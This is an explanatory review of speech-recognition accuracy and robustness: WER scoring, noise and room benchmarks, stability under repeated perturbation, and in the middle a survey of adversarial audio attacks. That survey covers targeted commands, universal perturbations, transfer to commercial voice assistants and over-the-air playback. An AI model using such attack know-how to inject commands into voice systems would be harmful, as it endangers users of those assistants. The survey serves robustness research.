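# Robustness of speech recognition to repeated perturbations and homophone errors

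## How does a speech recogniser turn sound into text, and how are its errors counted?

In automatic speech recognition (ASR), a computer converts recorded speech into text. Dictation programs, subtitling and voice assistants depend on it, and often another program acts on the text before anyone reads it. A speech recogniser is a system that does this conversion, and an utterance is the stretch of speech it takes in as one unit. To judge the output, someone has to write down what the speaker said. This transcript is called the reference, and the scorer treats it as correct.

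Some recognition errors are intermittent. For example, a recogniser may get a sentence wrong while a lorry passes outside, but transcribe it correctly when the speaker repeats it without the noise. Systematic errors recur on every attempt because their cause lies in the recogniser or in the words themselves, so repeating the sentence does little to fix them. Following one utterance through the recogniser helps show where each kind of error can arise.

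### From sound wave to encoder

Suppose someone says "take two tablets at seven", which lasts about two seconds. The microphone turns air pressure into an electrical signal and the computer stores its level, commonly 16,000 times a second, so the utterance arrives as some 32,000 numbers. Those numbers also contain the fan, the traffic and the person at the next desk. The usual measure of how bad this is, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), compares the power of the speech with the power of everything else, in decibels:

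$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_{\text{speech}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}$$

At 20 dB the speech has a hundred times the power of the noise. At 0 dB the two are equal, and at −5 dB the noise has roughly three times the power of the speech.

Two recordings of the same word can differ in almost every raw sample, so most recognisers first cut the signal into short overlapping windows, typically 25 milliseconds long with a new one starting every 10. They measure the energy of each window in a few dozen frequency bands, which are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones, roughly as in human hearing (the "mel" scale). They then take the logarithm of each energy, which turns the two seconds of speech into about 200 columns of log-mel features.

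*OWSM-CTC* (Peng, Shakeel and colleagues, 2024) describes the next steps in an openly documented recogniser. A small network first merges neighbouring columns until each frame covers 80 milliseconds, which leaves 25 frames for our utterance. (Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser, keeps one frame per 20 milliseconds and would have 100.) The encoder, which in this system is a neural network of 27 layers, then replaces each frame with a vector of 1,024 numbers. Its layers mix information across the whole recording, so the vector for the moment when the speaker says "two" can also contain information about "tablets", which comes later.

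### Two sources of evidence about the words

No letter has appeared so far. The last stage, the decoder, has to choose the text, and older systems did this by an explicit rule. Write X for the audio and W for a candidate sequence of words. The best transcript is the W with the highest probability given X, and by Bayes' theorem that is

$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_W P(W \mid X) = \arg\max_W P(X \mid W)\,P(W)$$

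The theorem also divides by P(X), which is the same for every candidate and so does not affect which candidate is chosen. The acoustic model, P(X|W), gives the probability of this sound if the speaker said these words. The language model, P(W), is the recogniser's language prior, which gives the probability of the words before any sound has arrived.

The acoustic factor is practically the same for "take two tablets" and "take too tablets", because the words sound the same. The choice therefore depends on the prior, which correctly favours "two". But the prior can also outweigh good acoustic evidence. Suppose a speaker says "fifteen" and the sound fits "fifteen" three times as well as "fifty", but the language model gives "fifty" five times the probability in that sentence. The product favours "fifty" by five to three, so the recogniser writes the wrong number.

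Both effects show up in practice. In *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Bañeras-Roux, Rouvier and colleagues (2022) used stronger language models to reorder the candidate transcripts of a French system that had a separate acoustic model and a simple language model. The word error rate (defined below) fell from 15.45% to 13.24%. But the transcripts of some utterances got worse, and these utterances contained 1.23 times more marks of spontaneous speech, such as truncated words and hesitations. The researchers favour the explanation that the language models were trained on text with too few of these marks.

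Modern recognisers combine the two factors in one network, which learns P(W|X) directly from recordings paired with transcripts. The same weights hold what the network learns about sound and about likely wording, so the prior is still there but is harder to find and adjust.

### Four designs for the decoder

Decoders produce text in tokens, which may be letters, pieces of words or whole words. Four designs are in current use, and the difference that matters most for errors is how much the tokens already written influence the next one.

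Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) is the simplest. Every encoder frame receives one label, either a token or a "blank" that stands for no new output. The decoder then merges repeated labels and deletes the blanks. With letters as tokens and a dash as the blank, the frames "t t – w o o" collapse to "two". The frames "t o o" collapse to "to", and a recogniser needs a blank in between, "t o – o", to get "too". Many labellings lead to the same text y, so CTC adds up their probabilities:

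$$P(y \mid X) = \sum_{a \in B^{-1}(y)} \; \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid X)$$

Here T is the number of frames and B⁻¹(y) is the set of all labellings that collapse to y. Each label in the product depends directly only on the audio, not on any other label, so *End-to-end Continuous Speech Recognition using Attention-based Recurrent NN* (2014) describes CTC as an acoustic-only model. That description is slightly too strong for current versions. The survey *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021) points out that an attention-based encoder, which mixes information across frames, adds some implicit language modelling. Peng and colleagues go further and feed the predictions of middle layers back into later ones.

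A transducer uses the text it has already written as well as the audio. A prediction network, whose only input is the tokens written so far, runs alongside the encoder, and a joint network combines their outputs to score the next step. At each step the transducer either writes a token and stays on the same frame, or emits a blank and moves to the next frame. Our utterance, with 25 frames and five words as tokens, takes 30 steps: 25 blanks and five tokens. The transducer still moves through the audio frame by frame, and the output stops when the frames run out. *Exploring Neural Transducers for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Battenberg, Chen and colleagues, 2017) found that, on a standard test of telephone conversations, a transducer with no separate language model beat the best published CTC systems that had one.

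The encoder-decoder design loosens the tie to the clock. Its decoder writes one token at a time, and for each token it weighs all the encoder's frames afresh (this is "attention") together with everything written so far:

$$P(y \mid X) = \prod_{u} P(y_u \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{u-1}, X)$$

Whisper works this way. Earlier text strongly influences its output, and a user can supply some of that text. A prompt placed before the transcript has the same effect as text the recogniser has already written. The formula doesn't require the output to follow the order of the audio or to stop when the speech stops. The decoder ends the transcript by predicting an end marker, just as it predicts each piece of text. Peng and colleagues cite the risk of hallucinated text in designs of this kind as one reason for returning to CTC.

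In the newest design, a large language model replaces the decoder. An encoder turns the audio into vectors that the language model can accept as if they were words, and the model continues with the transcript. It computes the same kind of product as an encoder-decoder, but Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open ASR Leaderboard* that the language model has first trained on huge amounts of text and could write without any audio. Its prior comes from far more language than anyone has ever transcribed, so earlier words can influence the next one more in this design than in the others. How much they do so in a given system also depends on its training.

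As of March 2026, the leaderboard's open models included 32 that used a transformer decoder in an encoder-decoder design, 26 that used CTC, 12 that used a language model and 8 that used a transducer; some hybrids were counted twice. The most accurate models combine a modern encoder with a transformer decoder or a language model. CTC and transducer systems are somewhat less accurate but run several times faster.

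### Counting the errors

The standard score is the word error rate (WER). The scorer lines up the output with the reference so that as few edits as possible turn one into the other, then counts substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I) and divides by the number of words in the reference (N):

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Say the recogniser took a breath for a word and wrote "and take too tablets seven". The alignment looks like this:

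| Reference | – | take | two | tablets | at | seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | and | take | too | tablets | – | seven |
| Edit | insertion | | substitution | | deletion | |

Three edits over five reference words make a WER of 60%. The character error rate (CER) is the same calculation on characters. The reference has 25 characters, including spaces. The inserted "and" with its space adds four edits, "two" for "too" adds one, and the missing "at" with its space adds three, so the CER is 8/25, or 32%. CER is the natural choice for Chinese and Japanese, which do not put spaces between words. Bañeras-Roux and colleagues note that in French, a low CER can suggest that the wrong words were close to the right ones, differing in gender or number.

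WER can exceed 100%, because a recogniser can insert any number of words while N stays fixed. If the speaker says "yes" and the output is "yes I can do that", the four insertions give a WER of 400%. WER can also exceed 100% over a whole test set. On the *Open Danish ASR Leaderboard*, the smallest Whisper model averaged 145.71% across five collections of Danish speech in June 2026, and reached 283.23% on the worst of them.

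If the reference transcript is "take two tablets at seven" and the recogniser writes "take 2 tablets at 7", comparing the texts literally gives two substitutions and a WER of 40%, although the transcript is correct. Evaluators therefore normalise both texts first. They remove capitals, punctuation and fillers such as "um", and choose one form for numbers and spellings. "7" then matches "seven" and the WER is zero, but writing "too" for "two" still counts as an error.

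The choice of normalisation affects WER and can reverse a ranking. Kacprzak and Fraś (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Digits*, compared two correct transcripts of the same Polish parliamentary speeches, one with numbers as digits and one with numbers in words. The WER between them was about 2.2%, and a number normaliser built for Polish reduced it to zero. On English speeches from the European Parliament, scored against a reference with numbers in words, Whisper had a WER of 8.46%, or 8.38% when prompted to spell numbers out. With numbers normalised on both sides, plain Whisper had 7.87% and the prompted version 8.36%. The prompt had therefore made recognition worse, although it had slightly improved the first score.

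Normalisers also introduce errors. Whisper's English normaliser removes commas before processing numbers, so the reference "One hundred, two, one, one" becomes the single word "10211". The equally correct output "100, 2, 1, 1" remains four words, and Kacprzak and Fraś report a resulting WER of 400%. For other languages, the same software leaves numbers unchanged. WERs are therefore hard to compare unless the normaliser is reported.

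### Kinds of error

Substitution, deletion and insertion describe what happened to the text but not what caused the error. A second set of names is more useful for describing causes. The examples here are made up.

| Error | Spoken | Written |
|---|---|---|
| Homophone: another word with the same sound | take two tablets | take too tablets |
| Near-homophone: a small difference in sound | wait fifteen minutes | wait fifty minutes |
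| Shifted word boundary: the same sounds, divided differently | give a name | give an aim |
| Dropped word | do not stop | do stop |
| Hallucination: fluent text with no basis in the audio | (silence) | thank you for watching |
| Loop: a phrase the decoder repeats over and over | take two tablets | take two tablets two tablets two tablets two tablets |

WER does not reflect how serious these errors are. The loop gives a WER of 200%, though any reader would spot it and could recover the sentence. The dropped "not" reverses an instruction but counts as one deletion, the same as a lost "the". A shifted boundary counts as two errors, though the speaker would hear none if someone read the transcript aloud. WER is simple because it weights every word equally, but this can hide differences in how well models recognise the important words. FLybot1050, Zhong and Bezzam (2026) report in *Voice Code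 Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* that two models both had a WER near 10%, but one preserved 87.31% of the critical values in the recordings and the other 78.81%.

### Accuracy on clean speech in 2026

The best recognisers now get only one or two words in a hundred wrong on carefully read English. Cohere's Transcribe led the Open ASR Leaderboard in March 2026 with an average WER of 5.42% over eight test sets. According to gmagazine, its WER was 1.25% on the cleaner half of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and 2.37% on the harder half. Meetings and company earnings calls raise the average. InfoCity's *Nvidia представила открытую ИИ-модель Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe для распознавания речи* (2026) reports that Nvidia's new model took first place among open models on the same leaderboard in October, with 5.33%. Other models have lower advertised averages, but gmagazine warns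 that not all of these cover the same test sets. 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026) reports that StepFun's model reached 1.7% in September on a separate index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

Differences of a few tenths of a point at this level deserve some suspicion. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) checked the reference transcripts of VoxPopuli, the European Parliament set that counts towards the leaderboard average, and flagged roughly 3% of the words as wrong. A recogniser that wrote exactly what the speakers said would be marked wrong on each of those words. The highest-scoring open models often reproduced the mistaken reference instead.

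## How far do transcripts degrade under noise, distortion and deliberate attack?

Speech recognisers achieve error rates of one or two per cent on recordings of people reading aloud, close to a good microphone. Voice interfaces often have to handle a phone line, a busy kitchen or someone talking from the far end of a room. To measure how much accuracy drops in such conditions, researchers take recordings with known transcripts, degrade the sound in a controlled way and count the extra errors. The change counts as a perturbation if a person would still hear the same words.

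### What each disturbance does to the signal

Additive noise, such as the sound of a fan or traffic, is the simplest case. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the ratio of speech power to noise power. Noise covers consonants such as "s", "f" and "t" first because they are much quieter than vowels, which usually survive. Background speech adds another problem because the recogniser may transcribe its words.

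With reverberation, the speech interferes with itself. The microphone picks up the direct sound first and then a series of reflections from the walls, floor and furniture. If s is the clean speech and n the noise, the microphone receives

$$y(t) = \sum_{\tau} h(\tau)\, s(t-\tau) + n(t)$$

The function h is the room impulse response, which is what the microphone would record if someone made a single sharp click where the speaker stands. Engineers usually describe its length by RT60, the time the sound takes to fade by 60 decibels. *FFASR* (Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, 2026) lists RT60 values for one office of about 0.9 seconds with bare brick walls, 0.6 with furniture and 0.3 with absorbing panels. Many consonants last less than a tenth of a second, so in the furnished office the end of "two" is still sounding when the speaker starts saying "tablets".

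Distance makes this worse because the direct sound weakens as the speaker moves away, while the reflections stay at roughly the same level and eventually dominate. If the speaker walks about, h also changes during the utterance.

The standard codecs for landlines (G.711) and older mobile phones (GSM) use 8,000 samples a second, which captures only frequencies up to 4 kHz. According to Saini and colleagues, most consonant energy lies between 2 and 8 kHz, so much of it never reaches the recogniser.

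Clipping happens when the sound is too loud for the recording hardware. The waveform stays flat at the highest value the hardware can store until the level drops. This removes the shape of the peaks and adds frequencies the speaker never produced.

Playing a recording faster shortens it and raises its pitch, though software can change the tempo or the pitch alone. At double speed, "take two tablets at seven" lasts one second and fills 12 or 13 of the 80-millisecond frames described earlier, instead of 25. To add a noise gap, the tester cuts the recording between stretches of speech and inserts a fraction of a second of steady noise, leaving every word intact.

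### One score for many disturbances

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, contains 114 perturbations, most of them in four strengths. For example, the researchers sped speech up to 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 and 2 times its normal speed, and shifted its pitch by between a quarter of an octave and a whole octave. They applied the perturbations to English audiobooks and TED talks and to Spanish audiobooks, and added real recordings of accented speakers, meetings and dinner parties.

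The basic measure is WER degradation, the WER on the damaged speech minus the WER on clean speech. A recogniser that goes from 6% to 16% has a degradation of 10 points. Because the perturbations differ a lot in severity, the researchers divide each degradation by an estimate of how much the perturbation harms the sound quality, then average the results. They get the estimate from DNSMOS and PESQ, two programs that predict the score human listeners would give a recording. A slight treble boost scores 11.6 for damage and the strongest white noise scores 100.9, so ten extra points of WER count almost nine times as much when caused by the treble boost as when caused by the noise.

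This seems fair in principle, since a recogniser should make fewer errors on speech that sounds almost normal. But speech can sound degraded and still be easy to understand, and the two programs sometimes disagree badly. For speech slowed to 87.5% of its normal speed, DNSMOS gives a damage score of 17.6 and PESQ gives 85.7, probably because PESQ compares the recording with the original and counts the changed timing as damage. Most people would easily understand speech slowed this much, yet its combined score is about 51, so the benchmark is rather lenient towards recognisers that make errors on it.

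The models that Shah and colleagues tested are now dated, but their comparison of Nvidia's Canary-1B with Whisper large-v2 is still instructive. At the time, Canary-1B led the Open ASR Leaderboard and Whisper large-v2 was tenth. The table gives both models' results in English; apart from the first row, the figures are normalised degradations, and lower is better.

| | Canary-1B | Whisper large-v2 |
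|---|---|---|
| WER on clean speech | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| White noise | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Environmental noise | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Filtering, gain, resampling | 18.2 | 12.7 |
| Speed, pitch and other effects | 15.0 | 2.8 |
| Echo and room acoustics | 15.3 | 4.5 |
| Average over all ordinary disturbances | 17.5 | 13.0 |

Whisper had the best average of the English models and Canary came fifth, although Canary made fewer errors on clean speech and was marginally better in white noise. Canary was weak on echo, real rooms, and changes of speed and pitch. Shah and colleagues suspect that Whisper's training data included film or music soundtracks and speech from many kinds of rooms. That would fit the pattern, but it is a guess from the results because they did not have the training data.

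In Spanish the contrast was much larger. Canary again had the lower WER on clean audiobooks, 3.2% against Whisper's 5.8%. On accented Spanish, Canary's WER was 205 percentage points higher than on the audiobooks, while Whisper's was 2 points higher.

Larger models were mostly more robust than smaller ones in the same family, except in the HuBERT family. The amount of training data seemed to matter little, but this finding is weak because the models also differ in design and in the kind of data they were trained on. The noise results are hard to compare with other studies because the main text lists signal-to-noise ratios from 10 to 40 dB, while the table of settings lists 0 to 30 dB.

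### Conversation is harder than reading

Most of the speech that Shah and colleagues damaged came from audiobooks and prepared talks. In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied the same damage to read sentences and to conversation, and got very different results for the two. Their benchmark, WildASR, covers English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They tested seven systems on it: Whisper large-v3, GPT-4o Transcribe, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen2-Audio, Deepgram's Nova 2 and ElevenLabs' Scribe V1.

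All the speech in WildASR comes from real people, because synthetic voices can make a recogniser look much better than it is. Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 21.7% on English children's speech, but 3.7% when a speech synthesiser read the same transcripts in children's voices. The synthetic voices had roughly the right pitch but lacked the hesitations and unsteady articulation of real children.

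For the environmental tests, the researchers set RT60 to 0.4, 0.8 or 1.6 seconds and placed the simulated speaker 4, 8 or 16 metres from the microphone. They passed the audio through the two telephone codecs, flattened the top 40% of amplitude values, and inserted three or five noise gaps of 0.2 or 0.4 seconds each. The table shows the average rise in error rate, in points, across the seven systems. Each cell gives the figure for conversation first, then read speech. English figures are WER and the others are CER.

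| Disturbance | English | Chinese | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverberation | 12.0 / 5.3 | 11.1 / 5.2 | 25.5 / 10.4 | 27.0 / 9.6 |
| Distance | 6.1 / 11.7 | 8.5 / 4.5 | 13.9 / 8.4 | 20.6 / 13.2 |
| Landline codec (G.711) | 0.6 / 6.3 | 2.3 / 0.8 | 9.4 / 1.6 | 5.3 / 2.9 |
| Mobile codec (GSM) | 3.0 / 1.1 | 10.4 / 1.6 | 14.1 / 5.4 | 28.0 / 2.0 |
| Noise gaps | 67.7 / 2.5 | 10.3 / 5.4 | 118.9 / 5.0 | 121.0 / 6.8 |
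| Clipping | 10.7 / 11.5 | 22.7 / 10.1 | 32.3 / 8.5 | 27.0 / 12.5 |

The noise gaps raised the WER on English conversation from 19.9% to 87.6%, but on read English only from 4.1% to 6.7%. They add at most two seconds of noise and leave every word intact, so masked consonants cannot explain the errors. On Japanese and Korean conversation, the error rate went well past 100%, so the recognisers must have inserted a great deal of text, and hallucination is the likely cause.

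It's less clear why conversation suffers so much more than reading. Tay and colleagues point out that conversational speech is more variable, but if that were the reason, the gaps should have done similar harm in Chinese, where they added only 10.3 points. A single bad system doesn't fully explain the difference either, since Gemini 3 Pro had an error rate of 3.8% on clean read speech and 61.2% on conversation with noise gaps, averaged over the four languages.

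For read English, most systems handled rooms and phone lines quite well, but single systems distort the averages. Nova 2 had a WER of 71.0% at a distance, while none of the other six exceeded 8.9%. Without Nova 2, distance adds about 3 points on average instead of 11.7, and clipping adds 4.4 instead of 11.5. The landline figure comes almost entirely from Qwen2-Audio, which had a WER of 48.3%. The landline codec added an average of 0.3 points for the other six systems.

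Independent listeners found the recordings much easier than speech recognition systems did, with an average error rate of 4.7% on samples from WildASR. This figure covers the whole benchmark, which also includes children's speech, accents and very short or cut-off utterances, so it is a poor guide to how well people would transcribe audio with any one kind of damage.

### The worst tenth of utterances

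The average WER can look acceptable even when a few transcripts are useless, so Tay and colleagues also track the 90th percentile (P90), the WER that only the worst tenth of utterances exceed.

In a hypothetical test of 100 utterances of equal length, 95 have a word error rate (WER) of 4% in mild reverberation and five have 40%. The mean is 5.8% and the 90th percentile (P90) is 4%. In stronger reverberation, 88 still have a WER of 4%, but 12 have 60%. The mean rises to 10.7%, which might look like gradual decline, but the P90 jumps to 60%.

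The researchers saw a similar pattern when they played reverberant read speech to Qwen2-Audio. Its overall WER rose slowly, its P90 rose faster, and the spread between utterances widened. They call the severity at which the P90 curve starts to rise steeply the "P90 elbow" and locate it with a standard method for finding bends in curves. A voice service operator could treat the elbow as a limit and ask users to move closer or repeat themselves when the audio is worse than that limit.

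The elbow is only as precise as the severity scale, and WildASR has just three levels of reverberation. An elbow found for one system in English is also weak evidence of where the elbow lies for another system or language. The P90 is calculated across different utterances, so a low P90 doesn't mean that one utterance would give the same transcript under another random sample of the same kind of noise.

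### Newer models at a distance

Several of the systems in WildASR were already old when the benchmark appeared. In September 2026, Saini and colleagues reported results for 24 openly available models, with detailed statistics for the top 15. They recorded 15 people reading English sentences in an anechoic chamber, a room that absorbs nearly all sound reflections. They then simulated how each sentence would sound in one of 14 furnished rooms with one or two sources of noise. The test recordings stay private, so developers can't have trained any model on them.

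| Condition | Mean WER | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the microphone, no noise | 4.4% | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| In a room, SNR of 14 dB or more | 10.1% | 6.7% | 15.1% |
| In a room, SNR of 8 to 12 dB | 20.5% | 13.9% | 29.5% |
| In a room, SNR of −2 to 6 dB | 41.3% | 28.4% | 57.0% |

The 15 models perform almost equally well under good conditions, but in the noisiest rooms the best and worst differ by almost 29 percentage points in WER. A ranking on clean speech is therefore a poor guide to robustness, as it was for Canary and Whisper. Heavily compressed versions of larger models did as well as the rest when the speaker was close to the microphone, but fell furthest behind in noise. When speakers moved while talking, WER rose by another 1.3 to 2.7 points on average. Two of the smallest Whisper models, outside the leading 15, had WERs of 117% and 137% in the noisiest rooms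 because they filled noise with repeated phrases or invented sentences.

The damage depends on more than the SNR. Lebryk and colleagues added white noise at 10 dB to real recordings and found little effect on the overall WER, though strong reverberation raised it for some of their models. In the simulated rooms, the WER was 20.5% at an SNR of around 10 dB. But those recordings combined the noise with reflections and distance, and the noise came from sources such as appliances and ambient sounds. This combination probably explains much of the difference, though the two studies also used different speech and models.

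*FFASR* has eight authors, seven of whom work for Treble Technologies, whose simulator produced the rooms, so it matters whether the simulation is realistic. In a test based on a real office, the mean WER was 29.0% with measured room acoustics and 27.7% with simulated ones. This is reassuring for most models, but some of the fragile ones differed by as much as 12.7 points, and one office is a small sample. The benchmark also excludes commercial services that run only on their owners' servers, because testing them would mean handing over the private recordings. Saini and colleagues give no human error rate for the same clips, and people would presumably miss some words at −2 dB too.

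### Disturbances designed to cause errors

An attacker can search for a change to the sound that makes a particular recogniser fail. Unlike the noise of a fan, this change is tailored to the recogniser, and it can be much weaker than random noise that causes as many errors. Researchers call the altered audio an adversarial example.

The threat depends first on the attacker's access to the model. An attacker with full ("white-box") access has the model's weights and can calculate how any small change in the audio would affect the output. Anyone has this access to an open model such as Whisper. An attacker with query-only ("black-box") access can submit recordings and read the transcripts, like any customer of a commercial service. Some attackers prepare the recording on their own model, without querying the target, and rely on the target making errors on it too, an effect known as transfer.

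An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any error in the transcript, while a targeted attack must produce text the attacker chose, such as a command. Some perturbations work only on the utterance they were made for, but a universal perturbation works on many, so the attacker need not know in advance what the speaker will say. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar systems, also separates digital attacks, which alter the audio data, from physical ones, which reach the microphone as sound.

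Shah and colleagues' benchmark includes two untargeted attacks with full access to the model. The perturbations ranged in strength from an SNR of 40 dB, at which their power is a ten-thousandth of the speech's, to 10 dB. Perturbations made for a single utterance raised the WER of Whisper large-v2 by 53.6 points on average, while universal ones, which are reused across utterances, raised it by 6.2 points.

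Robustness to ordinary disturbances poorly predicted robustness to attack. The large version of wav2vec 2.0, an older CTC model, had the worst average under ordinary disturbances of the nine English models in the main comparison. Yet its WER rose by 31.1 points under the attacks on single utterances, the smallest increase. From this and similar results, Shah and colleagues conclude that CTC models resist attack better than other designs.

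Their detailed results cast doubt on that conclusion. The advantage of wav2vec 2.0 over Whisper comes from the TED talks, where its WER rose by 17.9 points and Whisper's by 63.6. On audiobooks the two rose almost equally, by 44.3 and 43.6 points. Wav2vec 2.0 did worse than Whisper against universal perturbations, with an average rise of 16.6 points. The finding about ordinary noise still holds on the audiobooks alone, where ordinary disturbances harmed wav2vec 2.0 about five times as much as Whisper, while attacks on single utterances harmed both about equally.

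### Attacks on systems the attacker cannot inspect

Tests that give the attacker full access to a model overstate the danger to a commercial service that keeps its weights secret. Such a service is at risk mainly if attacks built on other models transfer to it, and for a long time the evidence suggested that they seldom do. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) cites experiments on DeepSpeech2 in which targeted attacks failed to transfer even between models that differed only in the random seed used for training. But in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021), five of ten commands prepared on one model transferred to others at a moderate SNR.

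*Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) offers a plausible reason why targeted attacks are hard to transfer. There are about 10²⁶ possible sequences of five English words, and a targeted attack has to produce exactly one of them on a model the attacker has never seen. An attack that only has to cause any error should transfer more easily.

*Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (2025) describes an earlier attack that used queries to imitate the target and succeeded against Google Assistant, Google Home, Microsoft Cortana and Amazon Echo. The attack needed many queries, which cost money and might attract the provider's attention.

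In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest recent evidence that attacks transfer between models. They prepared untargeted attacks using only the small version of Whisper, then tested the same audio on other models. The WER reached 52.96% on a large Whisper model, and 39.80% and 42.12% on two CTC models with quite different designs. Most of the older attacks they tried for comparison had little effect on the CTC models.

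These figures measure only how inaccurate the transcripts became, and making an unknown model output a chosen command would probably be harder. But they suggest that how well an attack transfers between models depends heavily on the method, so a system that withstands current published attacks may still fail against a new one.

How well a defence works also depends on the attack. Training the small Whisper model on adversarial examples cut its WER under one older attack from 99.52% to 6.11%, but under Liao and colleagues' new attack only from 75.43% to 71.26%. They attribute this to most defences assuming that an attacker adds a small amount of noise to the recording, whereas their attack changes the speech in another way.

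Much less is known about recognisers built on large language models. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) demonstrates universal attacks, mainly on Qwen2-Audio. These attacks require the model's weights, and the paper leaves black-box attacks to future work.

*Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) uses adversarial audio to protect people's privacy from commercial recognisers. It criticises an earlier universal and transferable method for noticeably degrading the audio.

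### Attacks played through a loudspeaker

An attacker targeting a voice assistant in someone's home usually has to play the sound through a loudspeaker. The room adds reflections and noise, which can destroy a finely tuned perturbation. A stronger perturbation is more likely to survive but is also easier to hear. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, notes that people can typically detect the attacks that work over the air, which limits their use. Detection is less of a problem for the attacker when nobody is in the room.

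## How much does the transcript change when the same utterance is perturbed again?

Most of the tests described so far scored many utterances but disturbed and transcribed each one only once. Someone who gives a voice assistant the same command every morning may care more about whether it keeps working than about the overall score. A recogniser is stable to the extent that its transcript stays the same from one attempt to the next, even if the transcript is wrong.

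Testers can repeat an utterance in four ways, and a recogniser that is stable in one of them may be unstable in another.

| Experiment | What changes between attempts | What a different transcript points to |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise | The random noise, at the same strength | Sensitivity to details of the noise that listeners ignore |
| Resending | Nothing | Randomness inside the recogniser or the service that runs it |
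| Rewording | The written instruction that goes with the audio | Sensitivity to phrasing |
| Compounding | Each step adds another disturbance to the last | Accumulating damage to the signal |

### Fresh noise at the same strength

Two bursts of white noise at 10 dB sound the same to a listener, but a computer draws every sample at random, so the recogniser receives different numbers each time. The first version of Speech Robust Bench, from 2024, had a measure for the effect of such draws, called WER variance (WERV). To compute it, Shah and colleagues made K noisy copies of each utterance, each with its own random draw. The first copies of all the utterances formed one dataset, the second copies another, and so on up to K. They computed one WER for each dataset and took the variance of the K results:

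$$\mathrm{WERV} = \operatorname{Var}_{k=1,\ldots,K}\left[\mathrm{WER}\big(\tilde{\mathcal{X}}^{(k)}, \mathcal{R}\big)\right]$$

Here X̃⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th noisy dataset and R is the full set of reference transcripts. If five datasets have WERs of 10.1%, 9.8%, 10.3%, 10.0% and 9.8%, the mean is 10.0%, the variance is 0.036 squared percentage points, and the standard deviation is 0.19 percentage points.

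The formula in the preprint has rᵢ, the reference for a single utterance, where R should be. It therefore mixes the variance of K scores for the whole corpus with the variance of K scores for one utterance. The corpus version is probably intended, because the text describes K datasets. For a test set with thousands of utterances, the two variances can differ by a factor of thousands.

Shah and colleagues ran the test on English audiobooks with K = 30, once with Gaussian (white) noise and once with randomly chosen recordings of environmental noise, both at 10 dB. Averaged over both types of noise, the large Whisper model had the lowest WERV of the seven models, followed by the large HuBERT model. But the ranking depended heavily on the type of noise. The tiny English-only Whisper model had the second-lowest WERV in environmental noise and the second-highest in white noise. Large Whisper was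 also much less stable in white noise than in environmental noise, while HuBERT was stable in both. DeepSpeech and one version of wav2vec 2.0 were more stable in white noise, while two other versions of wav2vec 2.0 were more stable in environmental noise.

For some models, white noise causes more variation than a random choice among different everyday sounds. This is surprising because white noise sounds the same every time. One possible reason is that it causes those models to make more errors. If a recogniser gets each word wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the variance of its WER over n words is p(1 − p)/n. A model with a WER of 20% would then have more than three times the variance of a model with 5%. WERV therefore partly duplicates WER, and a model can score well on it just by being accurate.

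### Why a steady average can hide unstable transcripts

Corpus variance has a more serious weakness. Suppose a test set has 2,000 utterances of equal length, and on each attempt every utterance has a WER of either 0% or 20%, as if by the toss of a coin. Each utterance then has a standard deviation of 10 points. But the coins are independent, so the ups and downs largely cancel in the average, and the standard deviation of the corpus WER is only

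$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{2000}} \approx 0.22 \text{ points}$$

Nearly every run would give a corpus WER between 9.5% and 10.5%, even though about 1,000 utterances switch between a perfect and a faulty transcript from one run to the next. A tester who looked only at the corpus WER would call the recogniser very stable.

The cancelling depends on independence. If any two utterances have a correlation of ρ in how their errors vary, the variance of the corpus WER over N utterances with standard deviation σ is

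$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left[1 + (N-1)\rho\right]$$

A correlation ρ of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation in the example from 0.22 to about 1.02 points. A shared cause could produce such a correlation, such as mixing the same noise recording into every utterance or changing the model between runs. A large corpus variance therefore suggests that errors in many utterances rose or fell together, or that a few utterances had very large errors, but a small variance is weak evidence that individual transcripts are stable.

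The same thing happens in practice, at least on a related task. In *Robustness Assessment of Large Audio Language Models in Multiple-choice Evaluation*, López, Kesiraju and Luque (2025) gave audio language models a recording and a written question with four possible answers. They kept the recording fixed and put the answers in all 24 orders. On one set of about 5,000 questions on speech, the accuracy of the model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B stayed between 62.0% and 63.4%. But the model gave the same answer under two different orders only 63% of the time on average, and it answered only 40% of the questions correctly in all 24 orders. Accuracy hardly changed between orders because the model gained about as many correct answers on some questions as it lost on others.

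### Measures for single utterances

To find this kind of instability, a tester has to compare transcripts of the same utterance before averaging anything. The simplest measure is the share of transcripts that change when the tester submits every utterance twice.

With more than two attempts, the tester can compare every pair. If tᵢⱼ is the transcript of utterance i on attempt j, and δ is 1 when two transcripts match and 0 when they differ, the pairwise disagreement over K attempts is

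$$D_i = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{j<k} \delta(t_{ij}, t_{ik})$$

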